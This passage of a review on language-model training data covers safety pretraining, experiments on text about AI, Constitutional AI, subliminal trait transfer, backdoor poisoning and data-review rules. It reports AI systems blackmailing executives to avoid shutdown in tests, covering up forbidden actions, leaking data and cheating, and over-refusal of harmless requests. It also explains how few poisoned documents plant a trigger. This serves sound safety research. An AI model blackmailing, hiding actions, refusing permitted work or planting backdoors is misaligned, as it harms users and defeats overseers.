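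The best time to start depended on the method used to generate text. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest models before and after instruction tuning, and starting after about 20% gave the safest models after mathematics fine-tuning. With SafeBeam, starting immediately was usually best, presumably because SafeBeam depends on a well-learned warning tag. But SafeBeam worked better with a delayed start against an attack that searches for text to add to a harmful request.

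These differences are hard to interpret because a later start also means less safety material and more time on safe pages alone. The researchers point out that more safety material did not consistently give safer models, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. But their error bars come from sampling each model's answers several times, so they don't show how much the results would change if someone repeated the pretraining. The one consistent finding is that the model trained only on safe pages was the least safe before post-training.

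*Similar Models Learn Differently* tests the effect of changing the training text late in pretraining. The researchers made six copies of a partly trained model with one billion parameters and trained each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. They then applied the same post-training to all six. After supervised fine-tuning, the copies scored within about a point of one another on refusals, general ability and following instructions. During DPO on general preference data, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy trained last on ordinary web text, compared with 24.0 points in the copy trained last on safety text.

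The effective collection of safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. Essays and guidelines about how AI should behave gave little or no protection. The safety text protected refusals only if it came last.

In the main experiment, the safety text amounted to about 1% of all earlier training. The benefit nearly vanished when that share fell to a few hundredths of one per cent. For a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, a developer who needs 1% would have to find or write roughly 59 billion tokens of safety text.

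### Documents about AI systems

The methods so far deal with harmful text about people. A language model also trains on text about AI, including science fiction, news stories and researchers' warnings about machines that deceive their makers. In post-training, the model then learns that it is an AI assistant. It may therefore behave the way such writing taught it that an AI is supposed to behave. The researcher Alex Turner named this possibility "self-fulfilling misalignment" in March 2025.

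*Alignment Pretraining* is the first controlled test of this idea. A team led by the research group Geodesic trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. It trained one model on ordinary data. For another, it used a list of terms to remove most text about AI and about hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, and the team repeated other text to replace it.

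Two more models trained on the ordinary data plus machine-written documents, which made up about 1% of their tokens. The documents took the form of research papers, news articles, lectures, science fiction and film summaries. In one set, AI systems face a difficult choice and do the wrong thing, while in the other they consider doing so but decide against it.

To test the models, the team had Claude write 4,174 questions based on articles, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI itself. The machine-written documents covered the same situations as the questions from articles and podcasts, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The team generated none for the textbook questions, to see whether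 the effect would carry over to them.

The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The models in the last two rows received the added documents only in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining, which used about a tenth as many of these documents.

| Change to the pretraining data | Base model, articles (%) | Base model, textbook (%) | After post-training, articles (%) | After post-training, told to be helpful, honest and harmless, articles (%) |
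|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 40 | 35 | 34 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 | 31 | 28 |
| Bad-AI documents added throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 21 |
| Good-AI documents added throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 9 |
| Bad-AI documents added at the end | 74 | 68 | 46 | 43 |
| Good-AI documents added at the end | 1 | 1 | 15 | 9 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The benefit extended to the textbook questions and did not depend on filtering the corpus. About three fifths of the gap between the ordinary model and the good-AI model remained after post-training.

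The bad-AI model was the worst of the first four before post-training, but afterwards it surprisingly chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model did. The researchers suggest the explanation that Li and colleagues gave for 4chan text, that a model with a clearer idea of bad behaviour is easier to steer away from it. But models given the same kind of documents at the end stayed worse than the ordinary model after post-training. The bad-AI model's score also dropped sharply early in midtraining, while it was still receiving bad-AI documents, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They trained only one model of each kind, so chance is a serious possibility.

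Adding good-AI documents lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by two to four percentage points. When the documents were added throughout, the score on one test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55%. The documents also did not stop emergent misalignment.

### What the two-choice test measures

A model that guesses at random between two options chooses the bad action half the time. The ordinary base model's 45% is close to that, and the bad-AI model's 51% is indistinguishable from it, so neither figure means that the model had a settled preference for deceiving people. Guessing can't explain the 74% for the model with bad-AI documents at the end.

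Small models also tend to favour whichever option comes first. The team asked every question in both orders, so this bias pulls scores towards 50%. The effect is probably small, because on most versions of the prompt the models picked the first option between 40 and 60% of the time. If a model at 60% defaulted to the first option on a fifth of the questions, a measured score of 45% would mean a true rate of about 44% on the rest.

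A more serious problem is that the added documents closely resemble the test. They discuss the same dilemmas, and even the textbook questions concern the same few themes, such as deception and avoiding shutdown. The team also tried stories, including public-domain novels rewritten to include a loyal AI companion, such as a new version of *Huckleberry Finn*. The stories helped much less. The researchers suggest this is because most of a novel is about other things, but they accept that similarity to the test may be the main reason the other documents did so well.

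The team also ran the questions on OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, ordinary models trained without the added documents. The seven-billion-parameter versions chose the bad action 17% and 15% of the time, close to the good-AI model's 13%. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, OLMo 2 chose the bad action 8% of the time, slightly less than the good-AI model's 9%. The OLMo models had much more training, so the comparison isn't fair, but good conventional training evidently achieves most of the same effect on this test.

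Choosing between two written options is also much easier than acting well during a long task with real tools, as the researchers acknowledge. They chose to train several small models they could compare, none of which could carry out such a task.

### Whether post-training swamps the effect

Many alignment researchers doubt that stories about evil AI matter much, because post-training has a much larger effect. Suppose that after pretraining a model is equally likely to play a good assistant or a bad one, and that extra stories about evil machines multiply the odds of the bad one by four. If post-training then lowers those odds by a factor of a million, they end up at four in a million instead of one in a million, a difference nobody would notice.

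The reply is that post-training can only reduce the odds of a character whose answers differ from the ones it rewards. In the language of probability,

odds after training = odds before training × P(rewarded answers | bad) / P(rewarded answers | good)

For an openly malicious assistant, the fraction on the right is tiny. For an assistant that behaves well in every situation training covers and badly elsewhere, the fraction is close to 1, so the odds stay roughly where pretraining left them. If such characters exist, stories about AI systems that only pretend to be obedient could matter a lot. Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly, and nobody knows how many of a model's possible characters are like this.

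*Alignment Pretraining* partly supports both sides. Turner worried about text already on the web, but filtering it out had only a modest effect after post-training, which shrank the gap between the ordinary and filtered models from 14 percentage points to between 4 and 10, depending on the instruction in the prompt. Adding documents had a more lasting effect. But the team's post-training was short by current standards and used no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples mostly covered toxic or dangerous user requests rather than power-seeking by an AI. Post-training aimed at the tested behaviour might have closed more of the gap.

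Removing text about AI has another drawback even if it works. A model that has never come across the idea of an AI deceiving its developers would be of little use to people trying to prevent such deception.

### Teaching Claude the reasons

Anthropic has tried related methods on much larger models. In 2025 it reported that AI models from several developers sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes one test, in which Claude Opus 4 monitors a company's email and finds that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Models sometimes resorted to blackmail in such tests.

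Anthropic now thinks that the behaviour came mainly from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). This is plausible, but *Alignment Pretraining* found that a model with almost no text about AI in its training data still chose the bad action 31% of the time. Blackmail is also an obvious move in that situation, and the web has plenty of stories about people who try it.

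The evidence about remedies is better. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several kinds of training. Training directly on situations like those in the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than later Claude models did.

Training Claude to advise people who face ethical dilemmas worked better. Although the dilemmas in these examples are the human's, the training cut Claude's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero and improved results on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the advice teaches Claude ethical reasoning as well as the right answers.

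They also trained models on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. This reduced misbehaviour on the test more than threefold, although the documents were unrelated to the test situations. The models that started out better behaved than the others remained so throughout later reinforcement learning. These results are encouraging for the idea behind *Alignment Pretraining*, whose own stories had done poorly. Claude may have been able to draw a general lesson from fiction because it is a far more capable model. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic's documents explained the reasons for good behaviour at length. Nobody has tested the two explanations separately.

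Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less optimistic account in *Interpretability team priorities update*, from Anthropic's interpretability team. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training carried over badly. But their best results come from a few tests and audits, and a score near zero on a blackmail test is weak evidence about how a model will behave with access to a real computer network.

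## Using machine-written data in place of human data

Models wrote most of the safety text in these experiments. If the trouble comes from people's writing, developers could also have models produce the example answers and preference labels. Many already do, but those models learned from human text and can pass on tendencies of their own.

### Answers and labels from written principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced the best-known method in *Constitutional AI*. They wrote a "constitution" of 16 principles about avoiding harm. One is to prefer the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

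The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful, which usually complied with harmful requests. Asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. They then prompted it to explain what was harmful about its answer and to rewrite the answer to remove the harm. They did this four times for each request, picking a principle at random each time, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

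Next, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful request. Another model received both, along with a principle, and had to choose between the two. The probabilities it gave to each choice became the preference label. The researchers combined 182,831 of these labels with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on them, and used it for reinforcement learning.

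Unlike a plain choice, a label that is a probability sets a finite target for the gap between the two answers' scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model described earlier, a label p makes the loss smallest when that gap is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 4.6 for a label of 0.99 and 0.4 for a label of 0.6. With β = 1, ideal training would then multiply the odds of the better answer by 99 for the first label and by 1.5 for the second. When the judging model reasoned in writing before it chose, it gave its choice a probability close to 1, and models trained on its labels gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting those labels to between 0.4 and 0.6.

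Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm, at the same level of helpfulness. The new models also explained their objections, while the older ones often gave canned refusals. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method, because the human labels came from a period when workers tended to reward evasive answers, while the workers who judged the final models had instructions to prefer answers that weren't evasive. Better instructions for the original annotators might have narrowed the gap.

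People still wrote the principles, 42,496 of the harmful requests and all the labels for helpfulness. A model wrote the other 140,335 harmful requests.

### How far developers rely on it

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) reports that model judges are now common in post-training because they are much cheaper and faster than people. Models also wrote the answers in Dolci, the preference data for Olmo. Anthropic has tested whether AI agents can carry out alignment post-training themselves. The agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers on safety tests, and Anthropic thinks such automation "could become practical in the near term". Anthropic did not test whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

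Nobody outside the leading companies knows what share of their data is machine-written. A California law requires developers to disclose whether they use synthetic data, according to ETO, which tracks AI legislation. OpenAI and Anthropic both list human-generated and synthetic data in their filings, but PYMNTS reports that neither names any datasets. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to follow their example, so later filings may be just as vague.

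### What the writer model brings with it

The model's first drafts in *Constitutional AI* were harmful because it had learned from human text and had not been trained to avoid harm. Text sampled from such a model still reflects the human writing it learned from, modified by any further training.

Model judges add biases of their own. Magistrali and colleagues list several found in earlier research, such as favouring answers that are longer, in a particular position or in the judge's own style. Human annotators have biases too, but theirs differ from person to person and partly cancel out, whereas a single model can repeat the same bias in every label.

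A developer can at least measure a preference for long answers. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a stranger effect called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the usual procedure for subliminal learning experiments. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining outputs, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

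Cloud and colleagues used 10,000 filtered examples per student in their number experiments. The trait also passed through computer code and written reasoning. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but it appeared for only some animals in the open model Qwen2.5.

### Why a shared base model matters

In the original experiments, the trait generally passed only when teacher and student came from the same base model or a very similar one. A simplified version of the mathematical argument explains why. Let both models start with the same weights, and suppose a little training on cat text changes the teacher's weights by d. Its outputs on number prompts then change by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how each output depends on each weight. The student trains to match those outputs, so one small step changes its weights by s = ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The overlap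 between the two changes is

d · s = η dᵀJᵀJd = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it, whatever the prompts are about. If d increased the teacher's preference for cats, s will tend to increase the student's too. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the overlap between s and d could be negative. Real fine-tuning takes many steps and uses sampled numbers, so the argument is only a guide.

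In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the models need to have in common. They trained many small students on numbers from teachers with an animal preference, and controls on numbers from ordinary models. The table shows how many students had a stronger preference than every control, and by how much those students typically exceeded their matched controls.

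| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median increase among those (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14 | 2.5 |

Every row has at least three times as many such students as chance would plausibly produce. The effect therefore does not strictly require a shared base model, but it is usually tiny without one.

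Tang and colleagues also looked for the part of the data that carries the trait. They replaced the teacher's numbers with numbers drawn at random, preserving only how often each one appeared. The effect remained at 40 to 92% of its original size in one family of models and 5 to 36% in another. At least some of the signal is therefore a slight excess of certain numbers, which no reader would notice.

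### How robust the effect is

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile side effect of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Qwen2.5 named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it named them in up to 50.4% of answers with its standard opening instruction, which gives its name and maker, and in up to 97.9% when the instruction in both training and testing called it ChatGPT. The effect weakened when the addition was much smaller or larger, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also nearly disappeared when they removed the standard opening instruction that the model had seen in training. But Tang and colleagues found the effect in a small model after training all its weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

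A trait that seems to have vanished may still be there. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained a teacher to prefer owls and then passed number sequences down a chain of ten models, each a fresh copy of the same base. The teacher mentioned owls in every test answer, the next model in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. The untrained base never did in 300 answers. Without the standard instruction, the tenth models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the owl direction on every prompt. (The averages cover three chains, two of which the researchers chose because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers.)

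Most of this research concerns animals, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that more complex traits can also pass through number sequences, including cheating in a chess game that the model plays as an agent. In that experiment, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for 32 possible tokens at each step, which carry far more information than the numbers alone.

Labels can also pass a trait to a model. Magistrali and colleagues had a neutral model write number sequences and a judge instructed to love cats choose among them. Training the neutral model on those choices with DPO made it favour cats more, and swapping the labels made it favour them less. But the researchers had subtracted a neutral judge's scores to isolate the bias, which developers don't normally do.

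Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used the judge's full scores instead. They found a clear but small effect in 17 of 46 usable setups. It typically changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%. They detected no transfer from judges of a different model family. When they repeated the experiment with judges that favoured undesirable styles such as rudeness, some of these tendencies reached the student's answers.

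### Deleting the harmful actions

Developers increasingly train models to act as agents, which use software tools over many steps. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) tested whether removing harmful actions makes machine-written agent data safe. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 records of agents at work, in which some steps were harmful. In one, an agent analysing students' quiz results slows down an unrelated campus printer-monitoring program so that its own task can run. Gemini then deleted the harmful steps. It also wrote a separate set of records that was benign from the start.

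Dixit fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on each set, then ran each model 1,000 times through a fictional scenario in which an agent can leak confidential information.

| Training data | Runs in which the model leaked information (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6 |
| ToolACE, a public set of tool-use examples | 7.3 |
| Benign from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0 |
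| Benign from the start, written by Gemini | 15.5 |
| Harmful actions deleted | 24.6 |
| Harmful actions included | 24.9 |

Deleting the harmful actions made almost no difference. Even the benign records more than tripled the leaking rate, and they accounted for over half of the 20-point rise in the model trained on the filtered set. Which model wrote the data also mattered, although the gap between Gemini and Claude was only just outside the margin of error.

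Dixit concludes that the adversarial tendency is spread throughout each record. That is possible, but there may be a more ordinary explanation. The filter left each record's opening message unchanged, which lists the agent's tools, including those for monitoring resources. The filter's instructions also called for deleting any step in which the agent checks its own permissions, which could teach a model not to check them. A careful reader might have spotted both differences.

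The result also needs repeating on other models and tests. The leaking rates come from a single scenario, and none of the models misbehaved in separate tests for scheming. Because Gemini wrote the records and Llama learned from them, a shared base model can't explain the effect. The study included no human-written records, so it can't show whether those would have been safer.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that synthetic data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

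### Whether human origin is the right worry

Machine-written data has several advantages over human data. If people had made the 182,831 comparisons in *Constitutional AI* at a rate of one a minute, they would have spent about 3,000 hours reading answers to requests designed to provoke something vile. A developer who changes a principle can have a model redo all the labels much faster than people could. Outsiders can criticise sixteen written principles more easily than tens of thousands of private judgements. Models can also write useful material that is scarce on the web, such as the stories about well-behaved AI that Kutasov and colleagues used.

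The drawback is that inspecting machine-written data reveals less about what is wrong with it. Someone can read a recruitment tract, identify the problem and remove the tract, but nobody can do that with a list of numbers. Deleting the bad steps from an agent's record may not be enough either. Generating the data with a model from a different family than the student should weaken subliminal learning, but Dixit's results suggest that it won't prevent every kind of transfer.

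Testing the writer model first is not a complete check either. Tang and colleagues trained some teacher models on documents that mentioned a favourite animal at the beginning, and others on documents that mentioned it at the end. Both groups had about equally strong preferences, but the teachers trained on documents with the mention at the end passed on much more of the preference to their students. A developer therefore also has to test the student, preferably with several different opening instructions, since a trait can disappear under one instruction and remain under another.

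Whether a human wrote a text is a poor guide to whether it is dangerous to train on. A model trained entirely on machine-written text would still inherit human vices through the model that wrote it, and could acquire new ones. In experiments by Vetter and colleagues, machine-written answers caused clear misalignment, while human-written pages on the same subjects did not reliably do so. Human text remains the main source of abuse and dangerous knowledge, so developers still have reason to check it for both. For machine-written text, they also need to know which model wrote it, how that model was trained and what instructions it was given. This is feasible for data they commission themselves, but much harder for the growing amount of machine-written text on the web, which rarely comes with that information.

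## How much of the work people have to do

Deciding whether a text is harmful takes judgement, and people can review only a tiny part of a training corpus. One trillion tokens is about 750 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 working hours a year would need 25,000 years to read them all.

Current corpora are several times larger. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining data. The table applies the same reading speed to Beam and Olmo 3.

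| Data | Tokens | Working years to read once |
|---|---|---|
| Beam, pretraining | 23.8 trillion | 595,000 |
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 5.93 trillion | 148,000 |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 100 billion | 2,500 |
| Olmo 3, post-training | 45 billion | 1,100 |

At $15 an hour, reading the Beam corpus once would cost about $18 billion, before anyone checked the readers' work.

Even the suspicious documents alone are too many for people to read. The keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues used to find weapons-related biology matched about 34.5 million documents. At a minute each, one person would need almost 290 working years to review them. The team's whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips.

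Some alignment datasets are small enough for people to read in full. At two minutes for each of the 260,000 preference pairs in Dolci, one person would need a little over four years of full-time work, and ten people would need about five months.

### From 491 pages to three million

For pretraining data, people define what counts as harmful and label some examples, and models apply the definition to the rest. Mendu and colleagues had two specialists, each with more than five years' experience of judging such content, label 491 web pages independently. When the two disagreed about a page, they discussed it and the team refined the guidelines.

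The specialists' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77. The formula is

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is how much the labellers disagreed and Dₑ is how much they would have disagreed by chance. These two disagreed 23% as much as chance would predict. A common rule of thumb asks for at least 0.8 before drawing firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones, so even experienced people with written guidelines found some of these pages hard to classify.

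GPT-4o then labelled three million pages, about 6,100 for every page the specialists had read. HarmFormer was trained on a sample of those labels, and most of its false alarms were on the same kind of news reports that GPT-4o had mislabelled. A flaw in the guidelines or the prompt can spread in the same way.

Anyone who changes the labelling model also has to check the new one against the human labels. Using the same prompt, GPT-4o found 79% of toxic pages, while Gemini 2 Flash found 55%, Gemma 2 found 23% and a version of DeepSeek's R1 found 3%. Mendu and colleagues had tuned the wording for GPT-4o, and without the 491 human-labelled pages they could not have seen how badly it worked with the other models.

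O'Brien and colleagues trained their biology classifier on far more examples, 198,184 documents. Experts had labelled the biology papers, but a language model labelled the general text. The researchers still had to decide whether to err towards removing too much or too little, and they chose too much.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested their classifiers on machine-written documents. They also read samples of what the filter had flagged and found that these contained the information they wanted to remove. Reading flagged pages is a useful check for false alarms, but it can't reveal dangerous pages that the filter missed. To find those, someone has to read the pages that the filter kept, almost all of which will be harmless.

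They also had to choose a threshold, and used 0.939 for their main result. Other thresholds gave different trade-offs between safety and ordinary chemistry and biology. Experiments can measure those trade-offs, but someone has to decide how much lost chemistry is acceptable.

### Small sets written or corrected by hand

People can have much more direct control over the examples that teach a model how to behave. In 2021, Solaiman and Dennison changed the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-3 with just 80 questions and answers (*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*). They chose sensitive topics, wrote down a position on each, and hired a professional writer to produce the answers. Seventy of the questions covered broad subjects such as history and technology. The other ten, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", addressed weaknesses they had seen in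 the model. No answer was longer than 340 words, so a person could read all of them in under two hours.

Three people then rated the models' answers to new questions, without knowing which model wrote them. The fine-tuned models followed the chosen positions better than the originals. They also did better than models fine-tuned on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, so the improvement didn't come only from well-written text. The effect was greatest in the largest model.

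The limits that Solaiman and Dennison describe still apply, although GPT-3 is long obsolete and developers now use far more post-training data. They write that their positions reflect "one cultural lens", that of the United States, and that choosing positions for large groups can marginalise minorities. The training also introduced new biases. In one test, descriptions of women changed from slurs and body parts to words such as "Independent", but also "Tomboy".

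A translated safety dataset still needs human work. For *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues machine-translated 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF examples into Hausa, a major West African language, and had people correct 3,000 of them. The software had softened the harmful language, so the editors had to restore the harmful meaning in the rejected answers. They also replaced Western organisations and situations with local ones.

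Before any of this training, the model refused all 500 harmful test requests in Hausa, but this was because its Hausa was too poor for it to give harmful answers. An automatic judge rated 96% of the refusals as low quality, and when the researchers read some of the output, they found that the model often hadn't engaged with the request at all.

Fine-tuning on the 3,000 corrected examples made the refusals more fluent, but the model also refused 40.5% of harmless requests. Adding the 7,000 uncorrected examples lowered that to 24.5% and improved fluency further. Lemofouet and colleagues never trained a model on uncorrected examples alone, so they can't say how much the editing contributed or whether quantity matters more.

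### What a random sample can establish

Suppose an auditor reads 4,000 documents drawn at random from a corpus and finds none harmful. If a share p of the corpus is harmful, the chance of this is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.075%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the harmful share is below that. For any large sample of n documents with none harmful, this upper limit is roughly 3/n.

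The next table applies this to the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's final mix, with one minute of reading per document.

| Documents read, none harmful | Reading time | Upper limit on harmful share | Harmful documents that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 7 hours | 0.75% | 23.5 million |
| 4,000 | 67 hours | 0.075% | 2.4 million |
| 40,000 | 4 months | 0.0075% | 240,000 |
| 38 million | 315 years | 0.000008% | 250 |

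A person can tell in two weeks of reading whether toxic pages make up 2% of a corpus or almost none of it, but would need several lifetimes of reading to confirm that a few hundred particular documents are absent.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every harmful document. If the auditor notices only 80% of them, the limit for 4,000 documents rises to 0.094%. Even an auditor who read every document would miss the lists of numbers that passed on a preference for owls, because nothing in them looks wrong.

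A sample of the whole corpus can also miss problems in one small part of it. If one language makes up a thousandth of the documents, a sample of 4,000 will include about four in that language. An auditor who cares about that language has to sample it separately.

### When a few hundred documents are enough

Whether a remaining share of 0.075% matters depends on what the documents do to the model. For general quality, the damage seems to grow gradually. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted different shares of the training data for small language models and measured how much worse each model became at predicting clean text. The results roughly fitted a power law,

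Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where ε is the corrupted share, Δ is the relative increase in a standard measure of prediction error, and C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. If a is 1, halving the corrupted share halves the damage, and if a is 2, it cuts the damage to a quarter. Simple theory predicts 2, but the measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training. Whatever its exact value, partial cleaning brings a partial benefit.

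Deliberately planted behaviour follows a different pattern. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models on data that contained a few documents designed to make the model write gibberish after a certain phrase. At every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 such documents were enough, but 100 were not. The larger models were no better protected, even though they trained on over 20 times as much clean text. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

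If 250 such documents were in Olmo 3's web data, a random sample of 4,000 would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of including even one.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may take more documents to plant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a more complex behaviour was much weaker, but still present, with only 2,500 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens. They warn that a filter would need to catch nearly all the poisoned documents to stop it.

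These numbers can't be used as limits for ordinary toxic pages, because the planted documents all repeated the same unusual association, which made it easy to learn. A set of 250 unrelated hateful posts has much less in common. In a separate experiment by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean data also slowly weakened the planted behaviour. But the results do rule out a single safe percentage for every kind of harmful data.

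### Clean data that makes bad data worse

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can even strengthen a planted behaviour. They told one copy of the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy fine-tuned on them never answered in German. They then mixed in 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

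Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation that works like simple algebra. Let a be how strongly the model connects German with the number task, and b how strongly it connects German with Michael. In the first 5,000 examples the task and the name always appear together, so any values with a + b = 1 fit the data. Training tends to make a much larger than b, so Michael's name has little effect on a question about something else. The clean lists have the same task without the name or the German influence, so a must be 0. Then b must be 1, and the name alone triggers German.

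The same thing happened with worse behaviour. In one experiment, a model trained only on examples of cheating gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, about the same as before training. When 80% of the examples were clean, the figure rose to 15.7% under the special instruction that had accompanied the cheating, but did not rise under a normal instruction.

A supplier's data could pass every test on its own, including a trial fine-tuning run, and still cause harm once the developer combines it with other data. Developers therefore need to test models trained on the final mixture, with instructions similar to those in the training data.

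But in the German experiment, the effect disappeared when the researchers removed Michael's name from the planted examples. It also required a minimum number of planted examples. Harmful text that enters a corpus by accident rarely has a single feature in common that the clean text lacks. A batch from one website or annotator might, but Clarke and colleagues tested only data they had arranged themselves.

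### What the rules require

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the Standardization Administration of China's national standard for generative AI services, sets numerical requirements for human checking. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, a developer must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer must not use the source. The developer checks again after collection and filters all the data before training.

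An appendix describes how to test the result. People check at least 4,000 random items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass. Software checks at least a tenth of all the data, and 98% must pass. The pass mark for software may be higher because keyword lists and classifiers miss things that people notice.

A 96% pass mark allows up to 160 bad items in 4,000. If testers used Mendu and colleagues' definition of toxic, FineWeb, at 3.9%, would pass about two times in three, and C4, at 2.1%, would pass almost every time. But the Chinese categories are different, and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image as well as violence, pornography and discrimination. The sampling rule would catch a badly contaminated corpus but has almost no chance of catching a few hundred planted documents. To deal with those, the standard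 separately requires regular inspections of models for hidden behaviours.

The rules for alignment data are much stricter. A person other than the labeller must approve every label meant to improve a model's safety. For other labelled data, people check a sample of each batch, and if they find illegal or unhealthy content, the developer must discard the whole batch. Many alignment projects are small enough to make this much review practical.

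It is uncertain how strictly Chinese companies follow all this. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is recommended rather than compulsory, although it supports the official registration of AI services. Its English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so quickly.

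The European Union relies more on disclosure. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Developers use the template to describe their main sources of data and their measures to remove illegal content, but it sets no sample size or pass mark. A separate, voluntary code of practice lists filtering training data as one possible safety measure for the most capable models.

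Elsewhere, companies mostly decide for themselves. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025.

### What developers disclose

There is still little public information about training data. The data filings by OpenAI and Anthropic in California don't name any datasets, and developers' descriptions of their filters have become less detailed over the years.

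The Beam report discloses more than most. It gives the size of the corpus, has separate sections on web pages, code and scientific documents, and covers testing of the finished model by outside specialists and company staff. It also reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Those figures are useful to people who want to use the model, but they are weak evidence about the corpus, because post-training strongly affects refusals.

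To judge a developer's data checks, an outsider would need to know how many documents people read, how the developer chose them, how often the readers agreed and how many harmful documents they found among those the filter kept. Mendu and colleagues published the first three for their test set. A developer could publish all four without revealing trade secrets about the contents of the corpus.

### The people who read the worst of it

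This work can harm the people who do it. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture for OpenAI, which wanted to train a detector for toxic text. They worked for a contractor, Sama, and took home roughly $1.30 to $2 an hour. All four workers Time interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. That May, more than 150 people who had moderated content or labelled data for large technology companies met in Nairobi and voted to form a union.

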